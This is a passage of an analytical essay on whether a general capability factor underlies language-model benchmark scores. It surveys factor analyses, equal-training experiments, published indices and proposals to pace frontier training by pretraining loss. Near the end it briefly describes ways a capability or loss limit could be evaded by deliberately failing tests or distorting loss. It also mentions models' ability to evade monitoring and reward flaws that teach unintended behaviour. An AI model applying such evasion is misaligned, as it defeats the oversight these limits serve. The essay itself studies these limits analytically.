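The same thing happens with a large pool of skills. If each test draws at random on a proportion $p$ of the pool, two tests share about $p^2$ of the pool, and the correlation between them is about $p^2/p = p$. To produce the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found, each test would have to draw on roughly 73% of the pool. Such a large overlap is plausible for benchmarks that nearly all require a model to read English, recall facts and follow instructions. Krakauer, citing Thomson, writes that $g$ "arises easily from overlaps in sampling processes".

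With that much overlap, having many separate skills starts to look like having a single ability in practice. A model with most of the skills in the pool will do well on most new tests that draw on that pool, but it could still fail badly on a task that needs something outside the pool.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another route in 2006, called mutualism. They suggested that skills help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary helps a child follow a mathematics lesson. In a simple version, skill $i$ ends up at

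$$x_i = K_i + m\sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

where $K_i$ is the level it would reach alone and $m$ is how much it gains from each unit of another skill. Take three skills with unrelated values of $K_i$, all with the same variance, and let $m = 0.2$. Solving the three equations shows that each final level depends on the skill's own $K$ and the other two in the ratio 4:1:1. The variance is then proportional to 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 and the covariance to 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, so the skills correlate at 0.5.

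Under mutualism, improving one skill would eventually improve the others, much as if they all depended on one ability. But the benefits would spread from skill to skill as training continued. Scores from finished models don't show this timing, so researchers would have to track the skills during training to tell the two explanations apart.

### Deep and contingent generality

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its own index, using benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance, well below the 79% in Zhu's table. Epoch's benchmarks include computer use, video and a factory-building game, and this wider range of tasks may explain some of the difference.

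All the weights in the first component were positive. The 12 benchmarks that accounted for most of the total weight had similar weights, from 0.19 to 0.30, so the component was close to a plain average of those 12.

The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates software or plays the factory game, and negative weight to video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

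Epoch estimated each of the table's many missing scores from the five most similar models. For a Claude model, those are often other Claude models, so this could exaggerate how similar Claude models are to each other. Still, the direction of the pattern fits Anthropic's known focus at the time, mainly coding and tasks with software tools.

Epoch used this result to ask whether the general component is "deep" (one ability behind every score) or "contingent" (separate skills that developers improve at the same time). AlphaGo seems to fit the contingent explanation, since it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models seem to fit the deep explanation better, because training on ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

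A perfect general factor can arise merely from how developers happen to spend their money. Suppose each developer divides its budget equally among ten unrelated skills, and a model's score on each skill equals the money spent on it plus some luck. The one-factor equation then holds exactly, with $g_i$ equal to the developer's spending on each skill, and the median score would be a very good measure of that spending.

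Claudiness seems to count slightly in favour of the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on coding with software tools, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch calls this weak evidence. It considers the heavy spending on specialised training data a stronger sign, because developers would have less reason to buy such data if skills transferred freely. But that isn't decisive either, since the specialised training might transfer well to other tasks.

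Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not trained on, to see whether the results follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, which would make exceptions look more common than they are.

What produces the common factor matters for forecasts even if it doesn't affect today's rankings. If the factor exists because developers improve many skills separately, scores could keep rising across the board for as long as developers kept funding each improvement. A buyer could then infer little from a high median about how a model would do on a task that no developer had worked on.

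### Model size

Scale is the most obvious of the possible causes that researchers can measure directly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) extracted three principal components from the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. Together they explained about 97% of the variance, and the first alone explained about 80%. Ruan and colleagues interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

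Within each model family, the components rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

$$S_i \approx t_f \log c_i + v_f$$

Here $c_i$ is the computation used to train model $i$, $t_f$ is how fast family $f$ improves as computation grows, and $v_f$ is the family's starting level. Ruan and colleagues used the components of weaker models to predict how stronger models would do on more complex tasks, and their predictions were more accurate than those based on computation or parameter counts.

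Developers usually build a family's small and large models in similar ways, so when the larger ones do better at everything, scale is the likely reason. But the less important components also tended to rise with computation, so scale could be improving one ability or several at once.

Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. The evidence comes from the scores of 4,395 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together. The logarithm of the number of parameters accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor.

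Kearns then built an alternative, the structured capabilities model, with two changes. The first replaces each score with a form of log-odds that allows for guessing:

$$\log\frac{\text{score} - \text{guessing rate}}{1 - \text{score}}$$

This suits scores that rise with size along an S-shaped curve, as they usually do. The other change adds size to the statistical model as an influence on each capability, with a separate error term for whatever size doesn't explain. Two factors of similar importance then replaced the dominant one. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory.

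The intermediate results suggest a different reading.

| Form of the scores | Size included | Largest factor | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | No | 72% | 16% |
| Log-odds | No | 41% | 37% |
| Log-odds | Yes | 41% | 36% |

Changing the form of the scores alone split the dominant factor, and including model size then made almost no difference, so the split doesn't show that the factor was a proxy for size. The three new factors also correlated with size, and each started to rise at a larger size than the one before. The first to rise covered tasks such as counting and simple parsing, and the last covered puzzles that take many steps. The factors might be three separate capabilities, or partly one capability tested at three levels of difficulty.

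A more direct check was to remove the effect of model size from every task and correlate the remaining differences in scores. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell by about a fifth. Size therefore accounts for some of the common pattern, but not most of it. The amount and quality of the training data could explain some of the rest, since two models with the same number of parameters may have learned from very different amounts of text.

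Treating size as an alternative explanation to ability is also questionable. Cars with larger engines tend to be more powerful, so adjusting for engine size would remove much of the variation in power without showing that power is not real. Likewise, if larger networks have more general ability, adjusting for size removes some of the variation in ability. Kearns acknowledges that the structured model is purely observational and cannot support causal claims.

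Kearns also tested how well the capabilities predict scores on new tasks. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task to fit the relationship between those capabilities and its scores, and then predicted the highest 20%. The errors below are mean squared errors in log-odds.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error on held-out scores |
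|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.637$), and about 70% of the gap came from one task, working out when someone could have gone somewhere. Predictions from size alone had a much larger error. Scores on other tasks therefore contain a lot of useful information that the parameter count doesn't, so the common pattern can't be only a proxy for size.

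Kearns excluded only the 181 models with incomplete results, so the sample may include near-duplicate models, which Ilić and Gignac removed from theirs. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, so skill at answering multiple-choice questions could have contributed to every correlation.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Researchers can give two finished models the same practice at a task, though they can't easily make them the same size. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied training on the test task, such as when a developer includes many multiple-choice questions in the training data without using any from the benchmark itself. They don't regard this as cheating, and they assume that nobody can prevent it.

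They compared 56 models trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe such practices in their technical reports. To allow for scale, they fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training computation, $c_e$ is the level at which a model starts to beat guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation.

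The newer models' advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the advantage shrank to half a point on each benchmark.

The researchers also deliberately created the advantage using only older models. They trained copies of these models on the same practice data and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, but the lead vanished after both groups had the extra training.

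Changing the test format helped the researchers identify what the newer models had learned. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a commonsense test, normally use "cloze" scoring, which leaves the answer options out of the prompt and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The researchers rewrote both tests as multiple-choice questions and scored MMLU in the cloze format.

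| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The newer models were much better at choosing from a list of options, but apparently no better at answering the underlying questions. Skill at choosing from options is close to a real example of one of Thomson's component skills. It raises scores on tests of academic knowledge, school science and common sense together, so it would contribute to a general factor. It would also raise the median of a set of mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

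The result for GSM8K is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches a model some mathematics as well as the style of the test. The older models may have caught up partly by learning a real skill that the newer ones already had.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that equal preparation strengthened the common factor. It should have weakened the factor if unequal preparation were the main source. They trained a separate copy of each of 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks, 1,464 copies in all, and gave every model the same practice data for a given benchmark.

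| Measure | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| First component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| First component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |
| Average agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the increase means two benchmarks typically agree on about 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

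Zhang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about cause than a factor analysis, because they changed the preparation themselves and kept the models and tests the same. Differences in preparation had mostly made benchmarks disagree. In the terms of the original proposal, these differences belonged to the peculiar part of each score, and reducing them made the common part clearer. The earlier experiment suggests that multiple-choice practice can add to a general factor, but such practice did not produce most of this one.

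The common factor also seems to come from the models' original training. The first component rose with the computation used in that training. Among models without instruction tuning, rankings by how well they predicted recent text before the extra practice largely matched their benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. The text dated from 2025, after the models' release, so they could not have memorised it.

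Some limits of the experiment probably make the common factor look stronger. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference that would raise all the correlations. Most of the benchmarks were multiple choice. The researchers also excluded six benchmarks on which the extra training had odd effects, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. These benchmarks might have correlated less with the others.

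Some signs of separate skills remained after equal preparation. Before it, the two mathematics benchmarks agreed less with each other (0.55) than mathematics did with commonsense reasoning (0.64). Afterwards, they agreed at 0.84, while mathematics agreed with the other categories at 0.66 to 0.77. This hints at a mathematical skill that uneven preparation had hidden, but the evidence is weak because there was only one pair of mathematics tests.

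Wang and Heckel point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) that equal training depends on the choice of practice data. When they trained one mathematics model on different datasets of the same size, its accuracy on a set of 500 problems varied by over 16 points. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one question with a known answer. The model then trains on the benchmark's questions without the answers, and receives a reward when its response matches its most frequent answer to that question.

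They applied this to a mathematics model from the Qwen family and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve their reasoning. In the published results, the further-trained versions led by an average of 27 points, and almost all of that lead vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's outputs and kept a consistent lead. So some additional training seems to produce gains that a little practice can't match.

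Wang and Heckel tested the model on a separate half of the problems to check that it had not merely overfitted the questions it was trained on. The results were nearly the same. It is still debatable whether the training reveals an ability the model already had or gives it a new one. The test shows that the original model can catch up with little training, which is consistent with both explanations.

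These experiments rule out uneven preparation as the main cause of the common factor in the models they cover. They don't show whether the factor comes from one underlying ability or from many skills that overlap or reinforce each other, because more computation could strengthen all of these. To find out, researchers would need to train a single skill, measure the effects on very different tasks, and repeat this for many skills. One underlying ability should produce broad gains, while Thomson's account predicts gains only on tasks that share components with the trained skill.

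### Prediction outside the usual benchmarks

Another way to judge the common factor is by what it predicts. Krakauer notes that part of the case for $g$ in humans is that it predicts job performance, education and health. A comparable number for AI should predict how well models do on tasks that weren't used to calculate it.

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) tested this on routine office tasks for the software company Kamiwaza AI. Models had to search text files, analyse spreadsheets and query databases with software tools. The benchmark has 19 question templates, and a program generates new values and files each time, so a model can't succeed by remembering answers. Most models attempted 4,560 questions.

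Roig compared the results for 24 models with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined ten well-known benchmarks. Five of the models show the range of results.

| Model | Index score | Rank on index | Office tasks correct | Rank on office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507 | 45 | 1 | 88% | 1 |
| Qwen3 32B (thinking) | 39 | 2 | 68% | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | joint 18 | 73% | 4 |
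| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 | 23 | 76% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 24 | 11% | 24 |

Roig concludes that the index is an unreliable guide to this kind of work, but the published scores support a milder conclusion. Across the 24 models, the rank correlation between the index and the office tasks is 0.56, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Without Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose index score was only an estimate, the correlation would be 0.86, so the index's large errors on these two models account for much of the disagreement. But nobody could have known in advance which two models to leave out, and a buyer relying on the index would have rejected two of the best four.

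The index tracked Roig's results on office tasks far more closely than the single benchmark that seems most relevant. That benchmark, τ²-Bench Telecom, is one of the index's ten components and tests whether a model can use software tools to help a telephone company's customers. Across the 18 models with τ²-Bench Telecom scores, its rank correlation with Roig's results is about 0.06, compared with 0.58 for the index. Combining varied benchmarks therefore measured something relevant to office tasks that the tool-use test did not.

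Roig's benchmark is also an imperfect measure of office work, because it has only 19 templates and small details of a question can change scores a lot. In one database task, models often guessed how the data were organised instead of checking. Telling them to check first and giving one column a clearer name raised the average from 19.6 to 29.3 correct answers out of 30. The smallest Qwen3 model improved from 1 to 26. Similar hints on a harder question made the best model worse, because it began to guess how the data were capitalised.

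A low score can therefore reflect one repeated mistake that a better instruction would fix, so any index may look like a worse predictor than it might be with well-designed instructions. This also makes it harder to establish what causes the correlation of 0.56, which is equally consistent with overlapping skills and with a general ability that the tasks measure imperfectly. The correlation does show that the common factor partly predicts performance beyond the benchmarks used to calculate it, but not reliably enough to choose a model for this work without testing it first.

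## Published indices and the decisions that rest on them

The index that Roig compared with office work has since changed substantially. Its publisher keeps replacing tests that have become too easy or that developers could have trained on, and on October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The new version is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general questions).

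| Evaluation | Task | Weight | Private or held-out | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many files | 15% | yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (rating of 1812) |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automating business software | 5% | yes | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | no | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% | yes | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
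| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% | no | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research in a terminal | 15% | no | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | yes | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers | 15% | yes | Claude Opus 5.5 (48 on its own scale) |
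| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 very hard expert questions | 10% | no | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |

Five of the evaluations keep their questions or answers private, which makes them harder to game, and together they account for 60% of the weight. When it announced version 4.2 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave that share as 40%, double the figure for version 4.1. Version 4.2 also dropped the science benchmark GPQA Diamond because it had become saturated.

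The index is still narrower than its name suggests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes it as mainly a text-based test in English. The company tests images, speech and other languages separately, so a model could have the top score and be poor at all three.

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest total, 58, but it leads only three of the nine evaluations. Five other models lead the remaining six.

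### Why the gap to open models grew

In version 4.3, the direct predecessor of version 5, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5 the gap is 12 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46, counts as open-weight. Its developer had not yet released the weights, and the best models that people could download scored 32.

Four new or heavily revised tests, which carry half of the index's weight, account for about 11 points of the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi. The two models are almost level on the other half of the index. Kimi trails by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 16 on CritPt. After weighting, these deficits account for about 8.5 points of the gap. On FrontierCode, Opus scored 46% and the best open-weight model 28%, so Kimi's deficit there adds at least another 2.7 points.

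The change in tests could have produced most of the difference between the two gaps even if the models had not changed, though someone who saw only the gaps might think that open models had suddenly lost ground. The gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private, and this is evidence against the explanation that private tests exposed models that had trained for the public ones.

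Difficulty probably matters more. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis started with 70 physics problems and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra leads Kimi by 27 points. If both models can also solve the 30 easier problems, Astra's lead on the full set would be $27 \times 40/70 \approx 15$ points. Removing problems that all the leading models solve is sensible, because they don't help to separate those models, but it widens the gaps between scores.

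Kimi's results also show that a model can score very differently on two benchmarks that share a format. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both have models work in a terminal. Kimi scores 67% on the first, the highest of any model, and 34% on the second.

### Ranking the top two models again

GPT-6 Astra came second on the index with a score of 57. Artificial Analysis published scores for both it and Opus 5.5 on four of the nine evaluations, which is enough to try other rules for combining scores on part of the index.

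| | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 42 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 63 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61 | 72 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 64 |
| **Average with the published weights** | | **57.3** | **58.7** |
| **Average with equal weights** | | **58.5** | **60.3** |
| **Median** | | **60** | **63.5** |

Astra is ahead under all three rules, so Opus's overall lead must come from the other five evaluations. However, Astra's CritPt score comes from a run at "high" effort, while its other scores come from the "max" setting. Astra would stay ahead under either average as long as its CritPt score was above 65.

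The weights matter more here than the choice between a mean and a median. Astra leads by almost 7 points in the science group. If science had about 35% of the weight instead of 25%, and the other groups shrank in proportion, the two models would tie on the full index. The published totals are rounded, so the weight needed for a tie could be anywhere from 25% to 42%. Someone who wants help with physics research could reasonably give science that much weight.

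A median over all nine evaluations would need further decisions. AA-Briefcase produces a chess-style rating from comparisons between models, and a rating of 1812 can't be meaningfully ranked among percentages. The evaluations also differ a lot in difficulty, which matters more for a median than for a mean. The best score is 78% on AutomationBench-AA but only 33% on GDP.pdf, where a model gets credit for a task only if its answer satisfies every criterion.

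A model's settings can change its score by far more than the one-point gap discussed above. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04 per task, and 35 at low effort, for $0.98. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at maximum effort, for $1.27. A buyer with a limited budget would do much better with Sol at maximum effort than with the top-ranked Opus at low effort.

### A separate index for progress

Frequent changes keep an index useful for comparing current models but make it a poor record of progress. Two days before version 4.2 came out, Artificial Analysis reported a score of 59 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. Eight weeks later, the best model in version 5 scored 58, although AI had not got worse.

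The company had already said in September that it had deliberately held back updates to keep the index stable while developers launched major models. Along with version 5 it introduced a second index, the Progress Index, which "tracks model capability over time on one continuous scale". The company can now make one index harder whenever the leading models catch up with it and keep the other comparable from year to year. Keeping scores comparable raises the problem of linking old tests to new ones, as it does for the ECI.

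### The bend in Anthropic's index

Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, based mostly on internal benchmarks, to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic (2026) first published the index on April 7 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. A day later, it changed the index's name so that readers would not confuse it with Epoch's public index.

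If AI were speeding up research, the index should start to rise faster. To test this, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its best scores up to a chosen date and another to its best scores after that date, then compared the slopes. It tried more than one date.

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

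Progress seemed to have sped up in both cases, but by very different amounts. The choice of breakpoint matters for the decision because, under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the overall pace counts as dramatic, and one ratio is above two while the other is below. The second ratio is especially sensitive to error because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, only two months before Mythos Preview. Over such a short period, an error of 2 points in the newer model's score would change the slope by about 12 points a year. That score was also hard to estimate precisely because most of the benchmarks in the fit were below the model's level, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of the method.

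Anthropic attributed the bend to advances by human researchers. *Overview*, a summary of the system card, reports that the company concluded the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than ever before. The index could not have shown what caused the bend, since the line would steepen in the same way whether people or AI systems had the ideas.

### What Claude Opus 4.7 added

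Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. A trend line fitted to Anthropic's best models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, within the usual error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio because the calculation uses only models that set a new record, and Mythos Preview already had a higher score. This is a weakness in the method, because a single exceptional model can bend the line upwards, and a more ordinary model released just after it doesn't count.

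The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the result supported a simpler explanation, that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model. An increase in size would give a one-time gain and be little guide to how fast the next models will improve. But the timing limits this argument, because Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could have helped much. People on either side should therefore have expected Opus 4.7 to be on the old trend.

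nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, made a different objection in November 2026. In the public ECI, OpenAI's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, and then by about the same factor. Each company may therefore have had one acceleration from the same cause, large-scale training in reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year later. The ratio of 1.9 in Anthropic's first fit agrees with this account. The 4.3 doesn't, but it is also the less reliable figure.

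The objection was a response to a newer finding. AP (2026) reported on November 5 that an independent group had found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That group had much better evidence than an index of test scores, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it.

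The first version of Anthropic's index also gave the reference score of 130 to the wrong model, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, an article by a statistical consultant. Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used the later one, whereas Epoch uses the first. Anthropic corrected this with Opus 4.7. The mistake stretched or shifted the whole scale, which changed both published slopes by the same factor and left their ratio unchanged. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* similarly says that a slope is meaningless on its own and only a change in slope is informative.

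The same article tried to check the index against METR's time horizons. The two matched almost perfectly among earlier models ($R^2$ above 0.99), and the fitted line implied horizons of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview and 19 hours for Opus 4.7. But METR's longest task was 30 hours, so the usual outside check could not confirm the Mythos Preview estimate, which people most wanted to verify.

A different mix of tests could also change the slope. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' general ECI scores with single-subject versions of the index. Most generations did better in software than their general score implied, and worse in mathematics. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, though, the mathematics score was within a point of the general one. A company that tracks its progress with its own benchmarks may mainly be measuring the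 skills it has chosen to work on.

### Pretraining loss as a rival measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that avoids benchmarks altogether. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of what AI models can do comes from one process, learning to predict a very large amount of text. The best measure of progress would then be how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss, or log-perplexity, is

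$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a perplexity of $e^{0.90} \approx 2.5$, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. At 0.70 the figure is 2.0.

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models and proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Pachocki expected new transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

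Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the first rate and about fifteen months at the second.

Three measures of progress now have three different bends.

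| Measure | When the pace changed | New pace divided by old |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch's public index | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Best score on Anthropic's index | Late 2025 or February 2026, as chosen | 1.9 or 4.3 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 |

These figures can't be averaged into a single rate of acceleration. Nobody knows how much ability a fall of 0.1 in loss represents, so a sevenfold change in one unit could be a much smaller change in another.

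Someone has to choose the text used to measure loss, just as someone has to choose the tests in an index. OpenAI used a fixed set taken from its own code, which is a narrower sample than any of the indices. Loss per token can also mislead when models divide text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second seems to have reached the range that Pachocki was worried about. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would fix this particular problem.

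### Why models with the same loss score differently

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but described three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first was that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning.

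The evidence was a comparison of loss with Anthropic's capability index. The index scores below are in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. The losses come from another Chinese account, by 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
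| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the index rose by 22 points, which would have taken more than a year and a half at Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses but scored 130 and 140 on the index. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

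The two measures differ because they describe a model at different stages. Loss describes the raw model, which only continues text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for solving problems, and it learns to work through many steps, check its answers and use tools. These skills may not improve its predictions of the next word in an ordinary document. The time a model spends on a problem also affects its benchmark score. Opus 5.5 has the same pretraining loss at every effort setting, yet its score on the Artificial Analysis index ranges from 35 to 58.

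Loss can still be a good measure of raw models. Zhang and colleagues found that ranking models by how well they predicted recent text gave largely the same order as ranking them by benchmark scores after equal training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress over that time came almost entirely from later training.

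In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast models would keep improving under a limit on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If this ratio were the same for the leading companies, the limit would cut the pace of progress by about half. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, particularly if companies responded by putting more effort into later training.

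### What Kaplan proposed instead

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily escape the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as able. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because flaws in the rewards can teach a model unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

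Kaplan therefore proposed tracking not only loss but also the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would cover reinforcement learning and separate questions that a capability index combines or ignores, since two models with equal scores could differ greatly in their ability to evade monitoring.

Developers could game an index used to set a limit too, but they would want low scores instead of the high ones they want on a leaderboard. A median would be a particularly bad choice, because a developer could lower it by making a model fail about half of the tests while it stayed excellent at the rest. Outsiders also can't recompute Anthropic's index, because it depends mostly on internal benchmarks. Larsen and colleagues thought that a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for measuring loss,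 and that a limit on loss would be worth having even though it is incomplete. Agreeing on a shared set of capability tests, and keeping it private and up to date, would probably be harder.

### An audit of academic studies

Researchers also use indices to judge other research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how far the language models tested in 18,574 academic papers were behind the best ones available at the time. It uses the ECI as its main scale, with the Artificial Analysis index and the human-preference ratings from Chatbot Arena as checks.

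The median gap was 10.45 ECI points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Still, more than half of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. That proportion was rising, including among papers whose models had scores on either of the other two scales.

The existence of a gap hardly depends on the index. Gringras and Salahshoor compared each paper's models with the highest-scoring one available, so any index would give a positive median gap as long as most papers hadn't tested that index's top model. The estimates of the gap's size and growth depend more on the index, because they assume that ECI points mean the same thing at every level. The best ECI scores have also risen faster since April 2024, so papers that stayed the same number of months behind would fall further behind in points.

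The index also determined which papers the study could include. The study calculated a gap for 12,668 papers, about two-thirds of the total. With an index that covered other models, that group would have been different.

Test dates made an even larger difference. Most papers don't say when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may be unusually careful in other ways, so the smaller figure may not apply to the rest, but it suggests that the headline number is much more uncertain than the choice of index alone would imply.

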